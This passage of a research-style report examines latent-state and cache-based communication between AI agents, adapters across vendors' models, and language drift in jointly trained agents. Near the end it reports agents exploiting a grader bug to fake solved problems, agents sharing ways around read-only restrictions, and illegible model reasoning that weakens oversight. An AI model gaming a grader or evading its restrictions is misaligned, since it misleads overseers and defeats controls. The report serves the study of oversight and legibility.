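| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Hidden states from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |

The last row shows that the message's content mattered, since hidden states from the wrong task were no better than no message. But Interlat's advantage over training on written plans was only half a percentage point on unseen tasks, which is within the variation between runs. With Llama 3.1 8B it was less than a tenth of a point. On a set of maths problems, training on written plans scored 38.4 per cent overall against Interlat's 36.9, although Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

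Interlat's often-cited speedup of up to 24 times compares short latent messages with full-length ones. A full-length message took 9.19 seconds to produce, because the sender still had to write out the plan to generate the hidden states. A message of eight latent steps took 0.39 seconds, or 0.20 seconds after further training. Even after that training, agents receiving eight-step messages succeeded on 60.5 per cent of unseen tasks, a little below the rate with no message. On seen tasks they succeeded 66.4 per cent of the time, above the rate with no message.

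Agents can score higher when they exchange latent messages even if the receiver gets no useful information from them. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) separates the effects of receiving any message, of the message's particular content, and of having a second agent. The relative sizes of these effects varied considerably between models and tasks, and similar overall scores sometimes hid opposing effects. Swapping in messages from other tasks, as Du and colleagues did, is therefore a more informative test than comparing final scores.

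### Reusing a cache while keeping the text

Some methods transfer key-value caches between agents but keep the text messages. In many systems, several agents process the same document or earlier message, and each one recomputes the keys and values for that text. The software can't simply copy them between agents, because they depend on the preceding text. If a critic agent's instructions are longer than a planner agent's, the same sentence starts at a different position and has a different context, so its cache entries differ.

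*KVCOMM* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a text's cache entries change when it follows different instructions, using stored examples of such changes in similar text. For a new piece of text, it finds the closest examples, corrects the positions and adds an estimated adjustment. If no stored example is close enough, the model processes the text normally and KVCOMM stores the result as a new example.

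This speeds up prefill, the stage in which a model processes its input. With three agents using Llama 3.1 8B, the average wait for the first word of output fell by a factor of 2.2 for short prompts and messages and 6.7 for long ones. With five agents, the last one started its output after 55 milliseconds instead of 430. The first agent gained almost nothing because it had nothing to reuse. Accuracy mostly stayed within about 2 percentage points of normal, but it fell by almost 5 points on a programming test with two agents.

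KVCOMM's agents still write every message in ordinary text, and that remains the slow part. Producing one token took about 21 milliseconds in these tests, so a 512-token message would take nearly 11 seconds. KVCOMM's saving of 375 milliseconds is about 3 per cent of that. LatentMAS saves more because its intermediate agents write no text.

But reuse costs nothing in readability. Liu treats it as separate from latent messages for a similar reason, namely that avoiding repeated work is no evidence of a more expressive way to communicate. The survey also describes RelayCaching, in which an agent writes its message as text and passes on the cache entries it computed while writing. The next agent can then reuse more than 80 per cent of them and start up to 4.7 times sooner. A company that wants faster agents can use either method and still have a complete written log. (A different method, confusingly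 named KVComm, does send caches as messages.)

### How far the results carry

All these experiments need direct access to the numbers inside a model, so researchers have run them on models they can download, most of them small. Du and colleagues note that their method does not work with models available only through a vendor's interface, which does not reveal hidden states. This restricts outside researchers more than vendors, because a company that sells a closed model can read that model's hidden states and could pass them between its own agents without telling anyone.

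Most methods also assume that both agents run on the same model. Liu puts twelve of the eighteen works in that group. These methods would suit the planner and the booker, but the airline's agent probably runs on a different model.

The tests mostly consist of questions with known answers. Real agents call tools, wait for other companies, ask the user to clarify and sometimes work for hours. Du and colleagues deliberately left out tools, document search and repeated discussion to isolate the effect of the messages. Results on maths tests don't show whether latent messages would help an assistant rebook a traveller after a cancelled flight.

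Results from different papers cannot be ranked against each other either. Liu declines to combine them in one table because the studies use different models, chips, prompts and definitions of speed. LatentMAS shows how much such choices can matter. In its original tests, it matched or beat text agents on most tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran it as a baseline, their own one-layer method was up to 23.3 points more accurate than LatentMAS, but only comparable to text agents overall. LatentMAS therefore seems to have done worse against text agents in their tests than in the original ones, on at least some tasks.

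### Is human language a bad medium for agents?

Some researchers see more fundamental problems with text than its speed. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do AI Agents Communicate in Human Language?*, argue that human language fits poorly with the long lists of numbers that models compute with, so agents lose information whenever they convert between the two. They also point out that language models are trained to predict text rather than to coordinate with one another, and suggest building models to communicate with other agents from the start. Du and colleagues add that a written plan usually follows a single line of reasoning and drops the alternatives, and that many of its words only make the prose flow.

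In the experiments, agents finished sooner when they exchanged internal states, because writing text is slow. The evidence that text makes agents less capable is weaker, since the same agents usually did almost as well when they communicated in text. Present models learned most of what they know from human writing, which may be why text suits them better than its mismatch with their internal states would suggest. The difference in capability might be larger for models trained from the start to exchange internal states, but these experiments all adapted models that had learned from text.

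Liu nevertheless prefers text between organisations and wherever people have to review what agents do. Zhou and colleagues' argument does little to weaken that preference. Even if human language is a poor medium for two copies of one model, it may be the only one that an airline's agent and a stranger's assistant share.

As a compromise for communication between organisations, Liu proposes sending both text and a cache. The assistant could send the sentence "Please reserve seat 14C on flight 150" with a cache that holds the details. A digital signature covering both would show that nobody had altered either one in transit. This matters because a check of the text alone can miss tampering with the cache. But the signature could not show that the two agree. The cache might lead the airline's model towards a different seat, or towards something the traveller never asked for. Liu therefore recommends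 that companies treat such a channel as an "untrusted binary interface". A cautious airline would act only on the sentence, which it could check, so the cache would add very little.

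## Can internal states be exchanged between different vendors' models?

An airline's agent and a stranger's assistant may share only human language today, but researchers have built adapters, usually small trained networks, that convert one model's cache into a form another model can use. A few of these adapters connect models from different developers. They work least well in the situation the airline would face, where the receiving model has not processed any of the conversation and the adapter has not been trained on the subject.

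### Why one model can't use another's cache

Two models' caches often have different shapes. Qwen3 8B has 36 layers and Qwen3 1.7B has 28, so eight of the larger model's layers have no counterpart in the smaller one. Models from different developers may also divide text into tokens differently. If "14C" is one token in the assistant's model and three in the airline's, their caches for the same sentence have different lengths.

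Even when the shapes match, the numbers mean different things. Training starts from random values, and nothing makes two models store the same information in the same place. Suppose one model represents an aisle seat as (1, 0) and a window seat as (0, 1), while another does the reverse. Both work on their own, but if the first passes (1, 0) to the second unchanged, a traveller who wanted an aisle seat gets a window seat. An adapter that swapped the two numbers would fix this.

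The task is harder for real adapters, since Qwen3 8B, for example, stores 73,728 numbers for every token. Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* that the differences between models also grow from layer to layer, because each layer builds on the one before.

*Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) replaced one Qwen3 model's cache with another's without any conversion. The models in each pair had identical cache layouts and had processed the same question. On four-option science questions, Qwen3 4B's accuracy dropped only from 87.0 to 83.5 per cent when it used the 8B model's cache. In the other direction, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 91.2 to 39.2 per cent. Two smaller Qwen3 models fell to about 24 per cent, which is no better than guessing. All four models come from one developer. *Agent Primitives* (2026) presents a set of building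 blocks for groups of agents, and avoids the problem by limiting cache exchange to agents that run on the same model.

Yang and Eshraghian described an early attempt to connect two developers' models in *Direct Semantic Communication Between Large Language Models via Vector Translation*. They trained a translator between Meta's Llama 2 7B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B that reached an average cosine alignment of 0.538, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

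### Adapters for models that have read the same text

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, got better results by letting the receiving model keep its own cache and adding a correction to it. Their method works as follows:

1. Both models process the same text, and each builds its own cache.
2. The software matches their tokens. It turns each of the receiver's tokens back into characters and finds the sender's token for the same characters, or the one that covers most of them.
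3. It matches their layers from the end, last with last, until the shallower model runs out.
4. At each matched layer, the adapter computes a correction from both caches and adds it to the receiver's. A trained switch turns the correction off at layers where it doesn't help.
5. The receiver writes its answer from the corrected cache.

If *C* is the receiver's cache at one layer and *S* is the sender's cache at the matching layer, the new cache is

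*C*′ = *C* + *F*(*C*, *S*)

where *F* is the adapter. Training changes only *F* and leaves both language models as they were.

The method worked across developers. When Llama 3.2 1B sent its cache to Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B instead of a written message, the receiver's accuracy was 4.2 percentage points higher on average and its answers arrived about 1.5 times as fast. With Google's Gemma 3 1B as the sender, accuracy on a general knowledge test was 45.9 per cent with the cache and 41.4 per cent with text.

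These gains say less about communication than they seem to. Fu and colleagues also ran the method with a copy of the receiver as the sender, and tried training the receiver further with no partner at all. Averaged over their four tests, the results for Qwen3 0.6B were:

| What Qwen3 0.6B had | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 37.0% |
| Further training, no partner | 41.5% |
| A written message from Qwen2.5 0.5B | 42.6% |
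| Cache-to-Cache with a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Cache-to-Cache with Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.0% |

Linking the model to Qwen2.5 raised its accuracy by 11 points, but linking it to a copy of itself added 9.5 points, so only about 1.5 points came from using a different model. Both models are also very weak by present standards, given that guessing would score about 25 per cent on these questions.

The correction can't replace the text either. When the translated cache replaced the receiver's own cache instead of adding to it, accuracy fell to 20.7 per cent. For the seat request, the airline's model would have to read the traveller's conversation before the assistant's cache could help, so the assistant would still have to send the text first.

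Later work made the adapters much smaller. The Cache-to-Cache adapter between Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 0.6B takes up 956 megabytes and has more than two-fifths as many parameters as the two models together. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) reduced the adapter to 39 megabytes by processing keys and values together instead of separately and compressing them to 128 numbers at each layer. Keeping only the nine most useful of its 28 layers reduced it to 13 megabytes. This smaller version averaged 31.3 per cent on a harder mix of tests, compared with 29.1 for Cache-to-Cache and 23.6 for the receiver alone. The 39-megabyte version took about four and a half hours to train on one chip. Both models come from Alibaba, though from different generations, and Rossi and colleagues leave other model families to future work.

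Khare's method, CacheFuse, has no adapter to train. It takes a weighted average of the two caches:

fused cache = *θ* × sender's cache + (1 − *θ*) × receiver's cache

If a number is 0.8 in the sender's cache and 0.4 in the receiver's, a *θ* of 0.5 gives 0.6. With Qwen3 8B as the sender and 4B as the receiver, the best setting raised accuracy on the science questions from 87.0 to 91.7 per cent, slightly above the 90.2 per cent the receiver reached with a written hint. The first word of the answer came after 0.12 seconds instead of 1.47. The complete answer took 2.56 seconds instead of 3.92, about a third less.

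CacheFuse is currently of little use to two different vendors. Khare tested only pairs from the Qwen3 family with the same cache layout and the same tokens, and both models had to process the same question. The 8B model could also have answered the question itself instead of sending its cache, with 91.2 per cent accuracy and no delay for fusing caches. When the 4B model sent its cache to the 8B model, written hints beat CacheFuse on all four tests. Plain averaging also fails quickly when the two models' numbers differ. At a *θ* of 0.5, the cache of Qwen3 1.7B lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy on the science questions from 52.7 to 39.0 per cent.

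### When the receiver has not seen the text

A seat request tells the airline something it doesn't know, so an adapter that sends one has to carry the content itself. Rossi and colleagues extended Latent Cache Flow to do this by condensing the sender's whole cache into a summary with one key and one value for each of the model's attention heads at every layer. For Qwen3 0.6B, the summary is about 115 kilobytes, however long the original text was.

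The test used questions that need facts from two paragraphs. The sender had one of those paragraphs and the receiver had the other, each mixed with four irrelevant ones. With the condensed cache, 25.3 per cent of answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 20.5 per cent with written messages of up to 200 tokens. The first word came after 48 milliseconds instead of 410, and the paper's headline figure of 8.5 times the speed of text comes from this difference.

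But a receiver given all ten paragraphs scored only 16.8 per cent. A summary of half the evidence can't contain more information than all of it, so the adapter must have helped in another way, probably by teaching the receiver how to answer this kind of question. The adapter had been trained on other questions from the same collection, and the text agents had not. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. The sender and receiver were also copies of the same model, so the speedup is not evidence about different vendors' models.

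Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, tested how much of a cache the receiver needs. They divided Qwen3 4B's cache into 288 groups and sent some of them to a second copy of the model. When the receiver could also see the question, it reached 88.3 per cent accuracy in school maths with ten well-chosen groups, compared with 91.7 per cent with all 288. When it could not see the question, accuracy was low even with 150 groups. An adapter that works well when the receiver also has the text may therefore fail when the cache has to replace the text.

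Their own adapter converts the whole cache, and they trained it in two stages. In the first, both models read the same text, and the adapter learned to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver had built for itself. Training minimised the squared differences between the converted keys and values (marked with a tilde) and the receiver's own:

loss = Σ ( ‖*K̃* − *K*‖² + ‖*Ṽ* − *V*‖² )

The second stage tuned the adapter so that the receiver wrote correct answers from the converted cache, with the question provided only some of the time.

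The experiment covered all six sender-receiver pairs of Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B, with six tests on each pair. When receivers were not shown the question, the converted cache beat both written messages and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of the 36 combinations. With the converted cache, the 4B model solved 91.4 per cent of school maths problems that only the 8B model had seen, while the six pairs solved between 19 and 57 per cent with written messages.

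The text agents were at a disadvantage because they relied on a message the sender composed. Forwarding the question word for word would have given the receiver all the information the sender had, in a few dozen tokens. Chen and colleagues themselves distinguish generated summaries, which can omit details, from forwarding the original.

All 36 combinations involve one family of models. Chen and colleagues also built an adapter from Mistral 7B to Qwen3 4B, two models from different developers. When the receiver was given the question, the converted cache outperformed text on all six tests. Without the question, it outperformed text on the three tests whose subjects were covered in the adapter's training and did worse on the other three. Cross-vendor requests would often fall outside the adapter's training too, since an airline can't predict everything a stranger's assistant will ask for.

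More designs are appearing quickly. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes another channel between models with different vocabularies, which leaves both models unchanged. Exchanging internal states has become much easier since researchers first tried to translate between Llama and Mistral, so it would be unwise to rely on technical difficulty to keep messages readable.

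### Access to closed models

All these methods need access to both models' internals, and training an adapter usually means running both models thousands of times. Liu attributes the field's recent growth partly to downloadable models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, because they made this access routine. Closed vendors' interfaces don't expose hidden states or caches, so an outsider can connect Llama to Qwen but can't connect two closed models this way.

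Vendors' reasons for withholding these states largely have to be inferred, but one likely reason is that the states would help competitors copy a model. The easiest part to copy would be the matrix that turns the final hidden state into scores for the next token. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, anyone who obtains 4,096 linearly independent hidden states and the full scores for each can calculate the matrix exactly with ordinary algebra. The remaining layers would be harder to recover, but a competitor could train its own model to imitate the states they produce. OpenAI and Google already encrypt the records of internal reasoning that they return to customers, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

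Privacy is another plausible reason. Fu and colleagues suggest that sending caches instead of text could improve privacy by exposing less content. Chen and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their receivers solved most of the maths problems from the cache alone. A cache hides its content from a person looking at the bytes, but not from a company with the right adapter. If the assistant sent the cache of its whole conversation, the airline could ask its own model what else the traveller had said.

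Upkeep would also be a burden, though computing time may be the smaller part of it. Chen and colleagues note that each new pair of models needs a new adapter. Latent Cache Flow needed four and a half hours for two tiny models, and most of that went on running the models, so larger models would take longer. A vendor that had promised partners a stable cache would also be less free to redesign it. Google's Gemma 4, for example, uses the same numbers for keys and values in some layers, a change that could break an adapter built for separate ones.

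These reasons apply much less to open models. If the assistant ran on Llama and the airline's system ran on Qwen, the two companies could build an adapter without asking Meta or Alibaba for access.

### Could there be a public standard for internal states?

So far, each adapter has served only one pair of models. A public standard would be a much greater threat to readable messages. If every vendor could convert its model's states to and from one agreed format, their agents could work together using messages that people could not read, and interoperability would favour that format over readable text.

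Dery and colleagues at Google DeepMind have built a small version of such a format. Each model has one adapter that converts its cache into a shared space and another that converts from the shared space into its own cache. Ten models would need 20 adapters, compared with 90 if each model had a separate adapter for every model it sent to. Adding a new model requires training only its two adapters.

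One experiment started with a model trained on several languages and trained one copy further on Russian and another on Spanish. The Spanish model processed the opening of a text, and the Russian model received its cache through the shared space and continued the text in Russian. Other experiments connected models trained from different random starting values, and a 16-layer model with a 4-layer one. With enough training data, the receiving models often predicted the rest of a text at least as well from the transferred caches as from their own.

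This is still far from an industry standard. The team trained all the models itself, using Google's Gemma 2 design, and none had more than 400 million parameters (excluding the embeddings). The models shared a vocabulary, although Dery and colleagues say the method doesn't require one. The main tests connected no more than three models at a time and measured how well a model predicted text, not whether agents completed a task. Fu and colleagues still describe it as an open problem to connect many models so that the resources needed grow no faster than the number of models.

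A shared space could also lower the commercial barrier. If a standards body published the space with an open model already connected to it, a closed vendor could privately train its two adapters against that model and send other companies only converted states. The vendor would not have to reveal its weights or original caches, so its model would be harder to copy. Two closed vendors could communicate without giving each other access to their models. Dery and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but it follows from their design. Vendors' main reasons to refuse would then be privacy and upkeep.

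The networking company Cisco has proposed protocols for exchanging internal states. Pandey (2026), in *Scaling Out Superintelligence*, calls for an "Internet of Cognition" in which agents share goals and knowledge as well as messages. He leads Outshift, the Cisco division behind the proposal, and told Fierce Network's *Cisco is building an “Internet of Cognition” for the next era* that MCP and A2A carry messages without any understanding of what they mean. His white paper describes three classes of protocol:

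| Protocol | What agents would exchange | Where it would be used |
|---|---|---|
| Latent State Transfer | Raw internal states | Especially local clusters of machines |
| Compressed State Transfer | Condensed features of those states | Slow or long-distance connections |
| Semantic State Transfer | Symbols, labels or formal logic | Different vendors, and work that involves people |

Pandey reserves the first class mainly for machines that work closely together and describes the third, which is meant for different vendors, as "human-auditable". So even a company that wants agents to exchange internal states expects them to communicate with another vendor's agents in a form people can check. The second class threatens readability more, because a long-distance connection can easily run between two companies and the white paper doesn't restrict it to one vendor's models. But the paper is a call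 to action and doesn't define a message format for any of the three.

A standard for internal states would also be hard to maintain. It would have to fix the size of the shared space and what its numbers mean, and a later model might hold information that the space couldn't represent. If the space changed, every vendor would have to retrain both its adapters or support several versions at once. According to Liu, latent channels make versioning, inspection and security harder. JSON rarely causes this problem, because a new model can usually read an unfamiliar field if its label is in ordinary language.

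If a standard did emerge, its messages might still be partly readable. An investigator could feed a disputed message into an open model connected to the shared space and ask which seat the message requested. But another model might give a different answer, and neither answer would prove how the airline's model had interpreted the message. The airline's booking system would still record a row and a letter, so the investigator would know which seat the traveller got but couldn't reliably tell which one her assistant had requested.

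Companies that run open models, trust one another and exchange long documents would have the most reason to adopt such a standard early, because they would save the most time and could start without a closed vendor's cooperation.

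## Do AI agents keep to human language when they could drop it?

A company that replaces text with internal states does so on purpose, because its engineers have to build an adapter. But text can also become unreadable without anyone intending it. When developers train agents together and reward them for completing a task, the agents' messages may gradually depart from ordinary human usage, which researchers call language drift. The messages would still consist of words and fit in the text part of an A2A message, but a person would misread them or not understand them.

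### Why success alone does not preserve meaning

Suppose one company trained the traveller's assistant and the airline's agent together, and rewarded both whenever the traveller got the seat she wanted. The assistant has to name one of six seat letters. If it writes "A" when she wants C, and the airline's agent has learned to take "A" to mean C, she gets her seat and both agents earn the full reward.

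There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways to match six letters with six seats, and all of them earn the same reward. Only one gives the letters their ordinary meanings. More generally, if the sender turns a seat *s* into a message *f*(*s*) and the receiver turns the message back into a seat with *g*, the reward depends only on whether

*g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*

Swapping the words around changes *f*. If *g* changes to match, the equation still holds and the reward stays the same.

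Agents that already know English start with the ordinary meanings and are unlikely to jump to another of the 720 codes. Instead, they drift from those meanings in small steps. Training strengthens whatever wording came before a success, including odd wording, and the partner adapts to it. Neither agent does worse as long as they change together.

### How two bargaining networks lost their English

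In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem at Facebook when they trained small neural networks to bargain in English. Two players had to divide five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. The items had different values for each player, neither could see the other's values, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then practised bargaining with each other for points.

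When both networks learned from this practice, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues prevented this by letting only one network learn while its partner stayed frozen as it was after the imitation stage. They also gave the learning network one update based on the human conversations after every four based on points. The resulting network could still converse with people, and it averaged 7.1 points against its frozen partner's 4.2.

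The messages were in English, but the meaning of some expressions still shifted. One version of the network also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, and it sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues think it had learned to expect that its offer would go through after those words, because people in the human conversations rarely went on bargaining once someone had said them.

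But freezing the partner also led the networks to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people, who often walked away. The version that planned ahead reached agreement in 57.2 per cent of its conversations with people, compared with 76.5 per cent for the network that only imitated them.

Separate vendors unintentionally give each other something like a frozen partner. The assistant's maker cannot update the airline's model, so if the assistant starts writing "A" for seat C, the traveller ends up in the wrong seat. This protects ordinary meanings between vendors even if they share no standard. A planner and a booker that one company trains together lack this protection, although the company could take the same two precautions as Lewis and colleagues.

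### Does talking to many partners prevent private codes?

In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) proposed the idea closest to the claim about interoperability. They observed that people keep to a common language because they have to talk to a whole community, even when a private language would be more efficient with one person. They expected agents with several partners to do the same.

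In their experiment, a questioner had to work out what was in a photograph it couldn't see. It read a caption and asked ten questions, and an answerer that could see the photograph replied. After each answer, the questioner produced an estimate of the image as a list of numbers. Both agents received a reward for the improvement:

reward in round *t* = *d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ

Here *d*ₜ is the distance between the estimate and the real image's numbers after round *t*. If an answer cuts the distance from 10 to 8, both agents get a reward of 2, whether or not the answer is grammatical.

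The agents first learned from human conversations about some 80,000 images. When a single pair then trained together, its language deteriorated. In one exchange, the questioner asked, "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answerer replied, "you couldn't be late teens, his". The agents seem to have crammed several questions or answers into one sentence.

Agarwal and colleagues compared this pair with two small communities, one with a single questioner and three answerers, the other with three questioners and a single answerer. For each batch of images, the software picked one of the three at random to talk to the agent on the other side. Sixty-one people then ranked the conversations from best (1) to worst (4). These are the average ranks:

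| Quality | Imitation only | One pair | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

The communities used language about as well as agents that had only imitated people, and they estimated the images about as well as the pair did. On its face, this supports the claim that having to deal with many partners keeps messages readable.

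Slower learning could also explain the result. All the systems trained for the same total time, so each of the three interchangeable agents received only about a third of the updates and had less opportunity to drift. The agent on the other side received as many updates as it would have in a pair and still kept its English, but its partners were changing more slowly and may have kept it from drifting, much as Lewis and colleagues' frozen partner did. Comparing the communities with a pair in which one side learned at a third of the speed would help to distinguish the two explanations.

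The three partners also started as copies of one trained network. Models from different vendors differ much more, which might make it harder for them to establish a private code.

### A shared code need not be a human one

Agarwal and colleagues' agents could already use English before they began communicating with each other. Other researchers have studied agents that start with meaningless symbols and have to give them meanings. In these experiments, having more partners often leads agents to develop a common code, but nobody outside the group knows it.

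Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, checked for a common language by having each agent play the communication game with itself. An agent should succeed if it uses symbols the same way when it sends and when it receives. In groups of two, the agents failed because each had its own way of expressing itself, which the other had learned to interpret. A common language emerged when the group had enough agents.

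A later experiment, *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), had a similar result with groups of three. Early in training, the receiver did something the sender had not intended in 44 per cent of successful exchanges. After 5,000 episodes, such misunderstandings made up only 6 per cent of them. When a fourth agent joined, the group settled on a common code again.

That last result matters for open networks because newcomers can learn a group's code. The need to be understood by strangers may therefore not keep the group's language ordinary.

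Agents with several partners don't always develop even a common code. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), one agent bargained with several cooperative partners, and the pairs it formed with them used the same combinations of symbols in different ways. The correlations between the pairs' usage ranged from −0.22 to 0.27, where 1 would mean identical usage.

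People would find it far too much work to learn a separate language for every acquaintance, but a language model can follow a new notation after reading a short description. Agora's agents negotiated formats for frequent exchanges and used English for the rest. An assistant could similarly write in English to strangers and in a private shorthand to the ten airlines it deals with most.

### Larger groups and slower learners

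If a code improves when it has to work with many partners, larger groups should have better codes. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) tested this with groups of up to 50 speakers and 50 listeners. A speaker saw a photograph and sent a string of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20. A listener then had to pick the photograph out of 1,024. The table shows how often listeners chose correctly with photographs new to the agents.

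| Group | Photographs of faces | Photographs of varied subjects |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| Ten pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| Fifty pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| Fifty pairs, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Increasing group size alone did not consistently help. Groups did better when Chaabouni and colleagues also had speakers imitate the most successful speaker in a random sample of the group. Imitation spreads a code more directly than waiting for agents to converge on one through conversation.

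Pairs of agents with similar scores could also have very different codes. Two pairs trained on the varied photographs scored within 0.23 percentage points of each other on those images, but on faces one scored 27.9 per cent and the other 68.5. A company that monitored only how often its agents succeeded could therefore miss a large change in how they communicate.

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) also found, in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, that larger groups did no better when all the agents learned at the same speed. They then varied the speed by giving each agent its own probability of learning after a game. When speeds were mixed, larger groups, with up to 20 speakers and 20 listeners, developed more stable codes, and speakers became much more likely to use the same message for the same object. The codes also became more regular, with similar objects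 getting similar messages. But the large groups still did not match the best result from a group of two speakers and two listeners.

What mattered was how fast the speaker learned compared with the listener:

*ρ* = speaker's learning speed / listener's learning speed

When *ρ* is high, the listener hardly changes, so the speaker has to find the few messages the listener already understands best. Almost any code works when *ρ* is low, because the listener quickly learns whatever the speaker sends. Rita and colleagues suggest that slow listeners, which large mixed groups are more likely to contain, act as a bottleneck that forces speakers to organise their language.

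This fits the two experiments that started from English. In Lewis and colleagues' final design, the partner did not learn, and in Agarwal and colleagues' communities, the partners learned at about a third of the usual speed. A listener that changes slowly seems to stabilise a language, but it preserves English only if it already understands English.

The airline's booking software accepts a seat request as a flight number, a row and a letter, and it doesn't adapt if an assistant starts using "A" to mean seat C. A language model can work out an unfamiliar shorthand from context. Language is therefore less likely to drift in fields that ordinary software acts on than in free text that one model writes for another.

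The evidence on group size is mixed. Fitzgerald (2019), in *To Populate is To Regulate*, reported preliminary signs that groups develop more general representations than single pairs do, but *Revisiting populations in multiagent communication* notes several negative results.

Most of this research used networks that are tiny by present standards. The speakers and listeners in Rita and colleagues' study had a single recurrent layer with 128 units and were never trained on human sentences. A present-day language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it has a much stronger tendency to keep using human language, but it is also far better at inventing and learning a code if training rewards that. The small experiments identify forces that act on a language, but not how strong those forces would be in current models.

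### Illegible reasoning during training

There is evidence that rewards in training can make a current model's writing depart from ordinary language. Anthropic reported an example in the system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes. In a few training environments with long tasks, the model's reasoning became illegible, with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. Anthropic had used two earlier Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts, and researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts.

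The sample comes from what appears to be a game of solitaire. It is full of skulls, arrows and chains of hyphens, and includes the German word "verdammt" (damn). A reader who knows the game could follow some of the plan. For instance, "9♥-drains-to-10♠-THE-MOMENT-10♠-is-free" probably means that the nine of hearts can move onto the ten of spades as soon as that card is available. Much of the sample is far denser. The blog's author thinks the text is closer to compression than to a language.

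The model wrote this reasoning for itself, not for another agent. It typically went back to a more normal style shortly before it called a tool or answered a person. This is what we would expect if the argument for interoperability is right, because something outside the model then had to understand the text. But another copy of the model might be able to follow the shorthand, so the observation doesn't show that the model would write clearly to a copy of itself.

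Reid and colleagues argue that training a model for a particular capability can make its reasoning less legible, and they cite this system card as an example. They say developers face a trade-off between capability and legibility, because reading a model's reasoning is still the best available way to detect deception. A developer that trained several agents together for speed or success could face the same trade-off with the messages the agents send each other.

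### What agents write when they share a space

Deployed agents have recently had several chances to develop their own language, but they have mostly used human language. *Import AI 472*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read a library of successful solutions.

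After about an hour, one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library and later through messages between agents, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" every remaining problem. Other agents objected in plain English. One said on the public board that it had reported the bug and called the conference "a sham".

Clark also reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. This happened in mid-June 2026, about a month before OpenAI's agents used another message board during the attack on Hugging Face. The agents on the wiki were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. The researchers could tell all this from the posts, so the agents had evidently written in a form people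 could understand.

Interoperability can't explain this, because the agents in each case apparently came from one company and didn't need a language that other vendors' systems would understand. In the DeepMind experiment, they all ran on the same model. More likely, the models had learned to use human language from human writing, and no later training had changed that. This is encouraging for readability inside companies, where the need to work with outsiders is weakest. But it also means readability depends on how developers train their models, which they can change without consulting anyone.

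Drift had little chance to develop in either case. The DeepMind agents worked through their problems in under an hour and a half. Lewis and colleagues saw drift when they updated the networks' weights, whereas a deployed model's weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. But its memory and instructions can change, and conventions can spread that way too. Reid and colleagues cite research by Ashery and colleagues in which groups of language models spontaneously adopted common conventions with no central authority.

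A space that agents from many companies share for months would be a better test. Moltbook, a social network with more than 1.5 million AI agents, looks like such a space, but Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 people behind the agents, or nearly 90 agents per person. The number of separately trained models is probably far smaller. Diversity among agents might discourage private codes, but a large population can be much less diverse than its size suggests.

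### Legibility collapse

Reid and colleagues call drift across a whole network "legibility collapse". Agents that coordinate over a long period can move from natural language towards formats that are more efficient or specific to one kind of work, until people need special tools to interpret the messages. This may happen because shorter messages save money or because a phrase that worked once spreads, even if no agent is trying to avoid oversight.

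They place this risk in open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure and no organisation has authority over all of them. A company can set rules for its own agents, and a marketplace for its members, but nobody is responsible for keeping messages legible on the open internet. The foundation that maintains A2A doesn't do this either, because the protocol regulates the structure of a message and accepts any string as its text.

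Legibility collapse is a prediction. Reid and colleagues describe what can happen, but the posts on the German wiki and DeepMind's board are so far evidence against it. There is better evidence for its separate components. Networks that train together have drifted from English, groups of language models have formed their own conventions, and a current model has developed a dense shorthand under pressure to succeed.

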